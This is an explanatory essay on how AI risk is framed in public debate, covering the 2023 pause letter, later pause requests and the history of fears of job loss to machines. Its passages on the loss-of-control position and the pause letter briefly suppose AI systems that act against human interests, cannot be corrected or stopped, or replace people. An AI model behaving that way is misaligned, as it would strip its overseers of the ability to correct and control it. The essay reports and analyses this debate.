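# How the public debate frames AI risk: automation, loss of control, misinformation and trust in institutions

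## What does it mean to frame AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people use their minds for, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, politicians, journalists and the heads of AI companies have argued publicly about how dangerous AI is, but they often have different dangers in mind. A trade unionist who calls AI dangerous probably means lost jobs. A computer scientist may mean a system that nobody can switch off, and an election official may mean a fake recording of a candidate.

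The AI systems in this debate are mostly large language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text until they can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. Many current models also handle images and speech. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

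A frame presents an issue by selecting what the problem is, who or what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. "AI is a labour problem" is a frame. A narrative is a frame told as a story about where a technology is leading, such as "machines replaced weavers, then typists, and lawyers are next".

### Goffman's frame and Entman's four functions

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson watched monkeys play-fighting and asked how they avoided a real fight. He concluded that they had to be able to signal to each other that they were playing, so that a nip did not count as a bite. *Methods of Analysis* (2019) describes the frame as a minor concept for Bateson that became a major one for the sociologist Erving Goffman in *Frame Analysis* (1974). In Goffman's sense, people use a frame to answer the question "What is it that's going on here?" *Framing Social Interaction* (Persson, 2019) gives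 his example of two people holding hands, who may be a couple, or one may be giving the other a manicure. The hands look much the same in both cases, so an observer needs a frame to know what the act means.

Goffman's frames are mostly tacit. Researchers who study news and politics usually mean something more deliberate by framing, and *Debates in Frame Analysis* calls present-day citations of Goffman mainly symbolic. The communication scholar Robert Entman offers a more useful account for political argument. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. He listed four functions of frames, which are defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, judging it morally and proposing a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news. Journalists who used it picked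 out a foreign civil war as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not contain all four functions, and many leave the reader to fill in the rest.

Wording alone can change which option people choose. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, but 72 percent chose the certain option. The psychologists then described the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance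 that all 600 would. This time, only 22 percent chose the certain option.

Frames in the AI debate seldom come in such tidy pairs. Someone who talks about jobs and someone who talks about extinction present different facts, so a shift in opinion may come from new information as much as from wording. Entman's point about omission applies better to AI. He observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions probably followed by war, and gave almost no attention to critics who wanted Iraq and Kuwait to negotiate. He also warned researchers that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers adopted it.

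### Frame, argument and evidence

An argument, unlike a frame, has premises and a conclusion, so anyone can ask whether the conclusion follows. For example, some claim that AI will bring technological unemployment, meaning loss of work because machines replace labour faster than new work appears. This claim needs at least two premises. The first is that AI systems will come to do most paid tasks more cheaply than people, and the second is that new tasks for people will arise too slowly to make up the loss.

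Evidence is separate from both the frame and the argument. Employment figures, tests of what AI systems can do and the record of earlier machines are each relevant to one premise of the argument, but may not be relevant to the other. So a person can accept the frame (the trouble with AI is its effect on jobs) and reject the argument, or find the argument valid but the evidence weak.

Commentators often conflate these. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a sceptical post about the AI company Anthropic, looks back at a 2023 open letter, sums it up as a call to stop before runaway AI destroyed humanity, and remarks that humans are still around. Against those who now predict the end of human work, it cites unemployment of 4.3 percent. That figure is evidence against the claim that mass job loss has already arrived. It is much weaker evidence against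 forecasts about more capable systems, and no evidence about whether people can control them. The sceptic still has a point about the forecasts, because no number of uneventful years can disprove a warning that gives no date.

### The open letter of March 2023

The letter that the post describes is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and it covers much more than the destruction of humanity. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The institute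 gave a partial answer days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which suggested a threshold based on the total computation used in a training run.

Near the top of the letter, the institute asks four questions in a row about whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda and untruth, automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace people, and risk losing control of civilisation. The questions don't state their premises, so readers supply their own. One long footnote, which backs the general claim that AI poses profound risks, cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of language models, alongside Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a study of effects on the labour market, without indicating which danger each one supports.

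Applying Entman's four functions separates the questions again. The letter leaves most of the causes and judgements implicit, and it lists remedies later without linking them to particular questions. The table matches the remedies to the questions by subject.

| Question | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and untruth | People cannot tell true reports from false ones | Machines that turn out convincing falsehoods cheaply | Deceiving the public is wrong | Watermarks and records of origin for synthetic material |
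| Lost jobs | People lose income and fulfilling work | Employers automate faster than society can adapt | Work has a worth beyond the wage | Well-funded institutions to cope with economic disruption |
| Nonhuman minds | AI systems surpass people and take their place | Laboratories choose to build ever more capable systems | Unelected company heads have no right to decide this | A lasting limit or ban, which the letter does not contain |
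| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or stop AI systems | A race to build systems that even their makers do not understand | Gambling with everyone's future is reckless | The pause, safety rules under outside audit, tracking of computing power |

The pause addresses the danger of losing control far better than it addresses propaganda or lost jobs. The Future of Life Institute made clear that the pause would not affect systems already in use, such as GPT-4, so propagandists and employers who wanted to replace staff could have kept using it for the whole six months. Watermarks do nothing to keep a powerful system under control. A six-month pause only postpones the question of nonhuman minds. The institute took up that question in a separate *Statement on Superintelligence* in 2025, where it demanded that AI far beyond human ability be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that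 it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

The vocabulary also shifts between the questions. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals and a computer analysis of newspaper articles and social media posts, and found that people describe AI as anything from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind". The institute used both ends of that range within three sentences, with "machines" that spread the propaganda and "minds" that replace humanity. A reader who thinks of AI as software may accept the question about propaganda but find the one about minds absurd.

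Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed or sent questionnaires to 37 of the letter's signatories and summarised the answers in Communications of the ACM. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly worried about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. All of them worried about how fast AI would displace workers. They also feared that people would stop trusting what they read, and some objected to the power of a few large companies. They signed to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, to hurry regulators or to get the public's attention. Thirty-seven people cannot represent the 31,810 signatories counted on the letter's page, but their answers show that a signature does not reveal which danger the signatory had in mind. A broad letter gathers more names because people with different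 concerns can sign it.

### What became of the pause

The pause did not happen. When the six months were up, Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had sped up their adoption of AI. A year after the letter, the institute acknowledged the failure in the title of its newsletter, *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024), and pointed to other progress, such as the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act, a law that had taken years of work. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed intense competition. In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, he still counts the letter a success because the danger has become a mainstream concern. He is not a neutral judge, and the spread of ChatGPT might have had the same effect without the letter. If he is right, the institute's definition of the problem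 became widely accepted even though its remedy was not adopted.

In 2026, similar requests came from inside the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July. They asked the US government for the means to slow AI development if necessary, which is a milder request than an immediate stop.

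Then on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, and as the most expensive and time-consuming part of building one. It adds that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend), according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

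A six-week delay at one company is much less than a six-month delay at every laboratory, and Amodei did not present it as sufficient. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control'* reported that he urged Congress to give the government power to halt the development of models too powerful to contain, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to train the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

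The same article includes a reply from David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". This rival frame performs nearly all of Entman's functions. The problem becomes rules that start-ups cannot afford, the cause is large companies seeking an advantage, and the implied remedy is to reject the plan. Whether small firms could afford audits and whether the most capable models are becoming too hard to control are separate factual questions, so Sacks could be right about the costs and Amodei about the danger.

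### Positions in the debate

Most of the public argument falls into six positions. Many people hold more than one, and researchers have published other ways of classifying the debate.

Those who see AI as another round of automation expect it to take over some tasks while new tasks arise for people, as happened with earlier machines. Those who fear a loss of control argue that people could become unable to correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. Some of them signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that named extinction as a risk. Optimists hold that the benefits of AI, in fields such as medicine and science, far outweigh the dangers, and that delaying it would therefore also harm people.

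Sceptics reply that AI is overrated, or that its critics wrongly focus on future catastrophes and overlook the harm AI does now. Another group argues that AI makes misinformation, which is false or misleading information whether or not anyone means to deceive, cheap to produce and hard to recognise. The last position is that AI might erode institutions even while doing exactly what its users ask. Institutions here are the lasting roles, rules and norms of bodies such as the courts, universities and the press.

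## What happened after earlier fears of automation?

People have feared losing their work to machines since at least the Industrial Revolution, when powered machines and factories spread through Britain between roughly 1760 and 1840. Those earlier machines did not leave most people without work, as people who see AI as another round of automation usually point out. But total employment can stay high while wages stagnate, or while one trade disappears and its workers never find anything as good.

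In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) distinguish three anxieties about technology: lost work, dehumanisation and the end of progress. The first is that machines will replace workers, at least for a time, and that inequality will grow. Dehumanisation meant dull, closely supervised factory work in the 19th century, but today it more often means having nothing useful to do. The third is the opposite fear, that invention is drying up and living standards will stop rising.

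### The Luddites, 1811–16

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in night raids and sent threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice. Many of them were skilled machine operators, and their complaints differed by region, though people now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes new technology.

The raids began around Nottingham, where knitters had used mechanical frames for generations. They objected to the wide frames that employers used to make cheap, inferior goods, and Mokyr and colleagues conclude that low wages and working practices mattered more to them than mechanisation. In Lancashire, weavers attacked steam-powered looms, but they also petitioned for higher minimum wages and an end to child labour, and the machines may have been mainly a convenient target in a dispute with employers. The Yorkshire croppers come closest to the modern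 stereotype. They trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, and they clearly wanted to stop the shearing frame, which could do the whole job.

The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 but set no minimum wage. After a mass trial at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged some of the convicted men and transported others to penal colonies.

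The general impoverishment that Luddites feared did not happen. As Mokyr and colleagues explain, the machines of the time could replace only a limited range of human activities and increased the need for others. Factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products created whole new industries, which economists of the day failed to foresee. A displaced weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. This was little comfort to the weaver, because factories wiped out the small workshops of handloom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815, and the earnings of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose.

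### Ricardo's chapter "On Machinery", 1821

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, had long believed that machinery benefited everyone. He retracted this view in a new chapter for the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, where he wrote that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

His reasoning relied on the idea that employers pay workers out of a limited fund. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on labour. One year, the capitalist has half his workers build a machine instead of producing food and other necessaries. At the end of the year he owns the machine but has only £5,500 left to pay workers, so more than half of them lose their jobs. He makes the same profit as before, so he has no reason to avoid building the machine.

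Ricardo regarded this as a rather special case. He expected higher productivity to increase saving and, eventually, demand for labour. He did not ask for limits on machinery, because he thought a country that discouraged it would drive capital abroad.

Why Ricardo changed his mind about machinery is less clear than popular accounts suggest. The Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) attributes the change to the collapse of weavers' wages, which he supposedly witnessed firsthand. The Stone Center took its account from Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), which says only that automation in the textile industry was the likely reason.

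When inventors mechanised spinning in the late 18th century, yarn became cheaper, and weavers, who still worked by hand, had more work than ever. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Crafts (2020) puts their average weekly pay at 75 pence in 1770 and 276 pence in 1805. Their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then power looms mechanised weaving too. By 1830 pay was back at 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

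Weavers' purchasing power dropped by less than their pay, because prices fell after the Napoleonic Wars. Power looms were still rare in 1805, so something else started the decline, probably the rush of new workers into a trade that was easy to learn. Still, a boy who took up weaving in 1805 could have seen pay in his trade fall by almost three-quarters before he was forty.

### The Swing riots, 1830–32

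Farm labourers had the simpler grievance that machines threatened their main winter work. This was threshing, or beating grain from its husk by hand with a flail, and it provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times.

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines. The unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. It was named after Captain Swing, the imaginary figure who signed the rioters' threatening letters. The labourers wanted to get rid of the machines and earn better wages. Many also resented cheap Irish labour. This is one reason Mokyr and colleagues think that people have greatly exaggerated the role of machines in both the Luddite and the Swing riots.

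Later evidence, however, links the Swing riots to threshing machines. In *Rage against the Machines*, the economists Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and old farming surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes where they found at least one machine and in 13.6 percent of those where they found none.

The comparison alone could mislead, because parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Differences in soil help address this problem. Farmers could profitably use the early machines only on wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils. Parishes on heavy soil therefore had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how angry their labourers were. They also had fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, though they had been no calmer than other parishes before 1830.

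By this method, each extra machine led to six to seven more riots in a parish over the three years. A plain correlation gives less than half a riot per machine. Caprettini and Voth attribute part of the gap to machines missing from their data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but published advertisements mentioned one in only 36 of them. The average parish had 0.3 riots, so the larger estimate is hard to take literally, but the direction of the effect seems reliable.

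They also found that winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those further away, presumably because labourers near a town could leave for other work. Threshing machines created hardly any of the new skilled jobs that made up for the work lost to other machines, and farmers replaced men with horses, women and boys.

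The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Yet according to Mokyr and colleagues, this was one of the few times that political action slowed mechanisation. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The abstract of the published article no longer includes this claim, so it is best treated as unsettled.

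### Engels' pause

The Luddites and the Swing rioters belonged to particular trades, so their experience is not enough to establish how British workers in general fared during these decades. Economic historians disagree about part of that wider history.

Historians disagree least about employment. Mokyr and colleagues find no sign of large-scale technological unemployment. They point out that working-class leaders complained about long factory hours, which would be unlikely if machines were abolishing work. New kinds of work also appeared. Crafts cites estimates that the number of lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families.

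Wages are more contentious. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), the socialist Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period from 1780 to 1840 after him. Output per worker rose by 46 percent in those years, but the average real wage, which is adjusted for prices, rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

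In Allen's explanation, new technology made the economy more productive from about 1800, but the economy could not grow without more factories, housing and other capital, because capital and labour were poor substitutes for each other. The return on capital roughly doubled, from near 10 percent in the late 18th century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the 19th. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment had to come from landowners and capitalists, who invested part of their growing income. By mid-century they had built up enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity. Population growth made the pause in wage growth worse, since each additional worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen removed population growth from his model, the pause disappeared.

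Others attribute the pause to bad luck. War and poor harvests made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, kept it expensive. Allen's model reproduces the pause without these events, though he does not deny that they mattered.

The size of the pause is also in doubt. Crafts recalculated the growth in output per worker with Allen's method and got 39 percent instead of 46. He also noted that the 12 percent for wages comes from an index by the historian Charles Feinstein, whereas the price index Allen preferred gives 18 percent. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated far higher wage growth, as did Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf in *Unreal wages* (2018). They pointed out that most estimates of annual income start from day wages, although nobody knows how many days a year these labourers worked, and instead used the pay of workers hired by the year.

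| Measure, 1780–1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's index | 12% |
| Real wage, Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |

By Clark's figures, there was no lag over the whole period. Allen replies that Clark's price index is flawed and that real wages pause even with that index. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher wage estimates. Humphries and Weisdorf think that an "Industrious Revolution" drove growth, which makes the higher figures less clearly good news. If annual earnings rose partly because people worked more days, daily pay rose by less.

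The other dispute is about who gained. Allen found that workers' share of national income fell from about 56 percent around 1800 to 44 percent by 1860. Crafts, using the same money wages, found that it rose slightly, to 60 percent. The difference comes from prices. Labour's share is total wages divided by the value of everything the economy produces, or wL/pY, where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, Y real output and p its average price. This equals (w/p)/(Y/L), so the share rises when the wage, measured in the prices of what the country produces, grows faster than output per worker.

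Workers, however, bought mostly food and housing, which became cheaper much more slowly than cotton cloth and other manufactures. In Crafts's tables, wages grew by about 44 percent between 1780 and 1840 when adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced, but by only 21 percent when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought. Output per worker grew by 38 percent. So employers were not keeping a larger share of the value of output from their workers, even though workers' living standards rose more slowly than output. Profits did take a larger share of national income, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

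Crafts therefore thinks that wages grew slowly because productivity did. Steam power, for instance, contributed almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. He adds that, judging by earlier experience, the population was growing fast enough to reduce real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, they rose by 12 percent in the half-century to 1820, which he considers a good outcome.

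By both Allen's and Crafts's estimates, the average worker's purchasing power grew very little for fifty years. Someone who started work in 1780 would have retired or died before it improved much, and handloom weavers lost purchasing power. The large gains after 1840 went mostly to people who had not been adults during the period of slow growth.

Wages do not measure dehumanisation either. Before the Industrial Revolution had properly begun, Adam Smith warned that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become". Factory owners used fines and locked gates to accustom people to fixed hours. The historian E. P. Thompson stressed this loss of independence, and Acemoglu and Johnson take up his point that automation pushed workers into unhealthy, closely supervised factories where they had little autonomy. Many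 people in the old workshops and on the land were poor, ill and underfed, but a weaver who moved to a mill for higher pay could still reasonably feel worse off.

### Keynes and the Depression

By the late 19th century real wages were clearly rising, and most economists had lost interest in the question of machinery. In 1896 Arthur Hadley, later president of Yale, observed that employment had increased most conspicuously in the trades where machines had improved most. Worry about machines returned with the mass unemployment of the 1930s.

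John Maynard Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as lectures in 1928 and revised it in 1930, after the Great Depression had begun. In it he popularised the term "technological unemployment". He thought such unemployment would pass, and compared it to "growing-pains". In the long run he expected a fifteen-hour working week, and he worried more about how people would fill their free time than about how they would earn a living.

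This forecast was more plausible than it sounds. Working hours in American manufacturing had dropped from 59.6 a week in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and Mokyr and colleagues report that the same rate of decline would have led to about 25 hours by 2015. In the industrialised West, annual hours per employee fell by about half between 1870 and 1998, from about 2,950 to 1,500. But between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, while college graduates gained less than one. Some of the less educated had more free time because they could not find work.

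Other economists of the 1930s argued about whether machines had caused the Depression. Ewan Clague, who later headed the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, predicted in 1935 that industry and agriculture would go on displacing workers faster than employers could reabsorb them, and that age and death would in time eliminate the surplus of older workers. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines", and blamed a price system that prevented new employment. Lonigan proved closer to the truth. During the Second World War the US government spent enormous sums and unemployment fell below 2 percent, even though farms still used tractors.

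The Depression also made people fear that progress was over. The economist Alvin Hansen argued in 1938 that population growth and innovation were exhausted, but the long post-war boom followed. In 1903, two years before Albert Einstein published his special theory of relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson had made a similar mistake when he wrote that scientists had discovered all the more important fundamental laws of physical science. Robert Gordon and other economists revived the fear of slow growth after the financial crisis of 2008. The earlier errors show how hard it is to foresee inventions, though they do not prove these economists wrong.

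### The Triple Revolution and the automation commission, 1964–66

Fear of automation returned in the 1960s, this time because of computers. On 22 March 1964, activists, professors and technologists sent US President Lyndon Johnson an open memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The memorandum's main subject was the revolution in "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights.

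The signatories expected almost unlimited production with fewer and fewer workers, and therefore rising unemployment. They asked for large public works, low-cost housing, public transport, redistribution of income, and union representation for the unemployed. They also wanted the government to restrain the use of the technology. Their ideas spread beyond economics, and Martin Luther King Jr. spoke of a triple revolution in his last Sunday sermon, a few days before his assassination in 1968.

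In 1964 Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the problem. Its members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr., and the economist Robert Solow. In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It argued that technological change does much to determine which people, places and industries suffer unemployment, but that how many people are out of work depends mainly on the total demand for goods and services. The memorandum had not separated these two questions.

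The commission was still concerned about people who lost their jobs. It proposed public service jobs for those who could not find other work, a minimum income for families and two years of free education after high school. These proposals resembled those in the memorandum, although the commission rejected the memorandum's forecast.

US unemployment fell from 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969, helped by a large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. This is roughly what one would expect from the commission's diagnosis. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who had been a member, later wrote that the spectacular jumps in productivity never came. Congress did not enact the minimum income, and a version that President Richard Nixon proposed in 1969 failed in the Senate.

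The futurist Martin Ford defended the memorandum in his 2015 book *Rise of the Robots*. He considers it premature rather than wrong, because American wages began to lag behind productivity around 1980 and labour's share of national income declined. These trends are real, but they concern wages and income shares, whereas the signatories had predicted ever fewer jobs. Economists also attribute the trends to causes besides technology, such as trade and weaker unions.

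### 47 percent or 9 percent?

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation over "perhaps a decade or two". Newspapers around the world repeated the figure, often as a forecast that half of all jobs would vanish.

Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, and did not try to predict how many jobs employers would cut. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged by hand, for each of 70 occupations, whether computers could take it over. They then trained an algorithm on these judgements and on official descriptions of how much each occupation depends on dexterity, creativity and social skills. They used it to calculate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and counted anything above 70 percent as high risk. They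 advised workers at risk to acquire creative and social skills.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in a 2016 paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that employers automate tasks rather than whole occupations. People with the same job title often do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, but about three-quarters of these clerks worked in groups or dealt with people face to face. Arntz and her colleagues used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and found that only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries.

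The two estimates are not fully independent, because Arntz and her co-authors started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and worked out how these related to what individual workers did. If the original judgements about 70 occupations were mistaken, the errors would affect both estimates. Both figures also depend on a 70 percent threshold, so they exclude a worker whose job has a 65 percent chance of automation. Someone who loses half of their tasks may keep the job, but their pay or the work itself may change considerably.

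A decade after Frey and Osborne published their 47 percent estimate, US employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls, and unemployment was below 4 percent. The estimate was wrong if read as a prediction of mass unemployment by then. It is much harder to check as an estimate of what computers could do, because employers may keep people in a job for years after a machine could do it, if people are cheaper or customers prefer them.

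## Does that history show that fears of AI are mistaken?

Many commentators think it does. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and writes that all the earlier ones proved wrong. The investor Marc Andreessen argues much the same. The argument runs:

- People feared earlier machines.
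- Their fears proved wrong.
- AI is a machine of the same kind.
- So the fear of AI is probably wrong too.

Even if the earlier fears were wrong, fears of AI may not be. The strength of the argument from history depends on how long the record is and how closely AI resembles the machines in it. The argument also has to be tested separately for each danger, because the record is long for lost jobs but very thin for loss of control.

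### Were the earlier fears wrong?

People did fear machines, but fewer predicted lasting mass unemployment than the argument suggests. Thomas Mortimer wrote in 1772 that he never wished to see sawmills, because they would put thousands out of work. But James Steuart, a leading economist of the same period, thought that machines would cause unemployment only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only temporarily. In 1907 the American economist J. B. Clark wrote that workers' well-being depended on progress, which could not continue without temporarily displacing some of them. Mokyr and colleagues regard this as roughly the consensus among economists by then. These economists predicted disruption, and it occurred, so their prediction should not be counted as a false alarm.

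In his 1930 essay, Keynes called technological unemployment a new disease, though one that would pass. Lewis claims that Keynes, too, noted that fears of automation had been wrong in every instance, but the essay contains no such statement.

The prediction that machines would leave a large part of the workforce permanently without work has failed repeatedly, over two centuries and across several very different technologies. That record is little guide to what happened to people caught in the transition, such as the handloom weavers. Mokyr and colleagues add that emigration to North America became more of an option after 1840, so new jobs at home were not the only alternative for displaced workers.

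### The lump of labour fallacy

Economists explain the failed predictions partly by the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. David Schloss coined the phrase in 1891 to criticise workers who limited their output so that there would be enough work for everyone.

The amount of work is not fixed. When a machine makes cloth cheaper, people buy more cloth or spend what they save on something else, and somebody has to produce whatever they buy. In 1900, about 41 percent of American workers produced food. By 2000 only about 2 percent did, and the 39 percent of the workforce no longer needed to produce food did other work.

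Anyone who counts the tasks that AI can do and subtracts them from today's jobs commits the fallacy of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. However, people who point out this fallacy sometimes claim too much. Work can grow without limit, but that does not prove that employers will want people to do it. A pessimist who expects AI to do the new work along with the old does not commit the fallacy.

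### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents an economic model of what has to happen for work to recover. Making a shirt involves many tasks, such as design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. The model places all the tasks in an economy on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered so that people's advantage over machines grows towards N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest.

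Automation moves I to the right, so that people have fewer tasks. A new task in which people are better than machines moves N to the right. The line always has a length of one, so an old task drops off the other end. In the simplest version of the model, people's share of the tasks is N − I, and this is also the share of income that goes to labour. What employers spend on labour is then:

wage bill = value added × labour's share

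Automation has two opposing effects on the wage bill. The displacement effect reduces labour's share of value added (what the economy produces, less the materials and services it uses up), because machines take over tasks from people. The productivity effect increases value added, because production becomes cheaper, and this raises demand for people in the tasks they still do. New tasks for people increase labour's share again, which is called the reinstatement effect.

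Mediocre machines can therefore be worse for workers than excellent ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre ones "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. It displaces the people who used to answer the phone but is barely better or cheaper than they were, so it generates little new demand.

American farming shows both sides of the model. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent. But the economy was shifting towards industry, where labour's share was much larger and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890 as factories created new jobs.

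Acemoglu and Restrepo then estimated the effects for the United States since the Second World War. The figures are annual percentages, and the wage bill is per capita.

| Effect on US labour demand | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |

For the forty years up to 1987, new tasks made up almost exactly for those lost to machines. After that, the effect of losing tasks to machines was twice as strong as the effect of gaining new ones. This weakens the argument from history, because the most recent decades before the spread of generative AI fit it worst. Still, by these figures, about three-quarters of the slowdown in the growth of the wage bill came from weaker productivity growth, not automation.

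Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement and reinstatement from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital did not explain, and they assumed competitive markets. If large firms gained the power to raise prices without raising wages, this method would wrongly count some of the resulting fall in labour share as an effect of automation.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical small economy, value added is £10 million a year and labour receives 60 percent of it. Employers spend £6 million on wages and employ 200 people at £30,000 each. When they automate some of the work, value added rises to £10.8 million, but labour's share falls to 50 percent. The wage bill drops to £5.4 million and, at the same wage, 20 people lose their jobs.

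What happens next depends on who does the new tasks.

| Stage | Value added | Labour's share | Wage bill | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £10m | 60% | £6m | 200 |
| After automation | £10.8m | 50% | £5.4m | 180 |
| Later, if people do the new tasks | £11.25m | 56% | £6.3m | 210 |
| Later, if machines do most of them | £12m | 45% | £5.4m | 180 |

If machines do most of the new tasks, the economy becomes richer than it would otherwise be, but no jobs come back. At a 45 percent share, value added would have to reach £13.3 million before employers needed 200 people again. The example holds wages fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real economy, wages might fall instead, and everyone could stay in work but be poorer.

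### Could AI do the new tasks too?

In 1983, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief expected human workers to become less important in production in the same way that horses had on farms, where tractors first reduced the need for them and then ended it.

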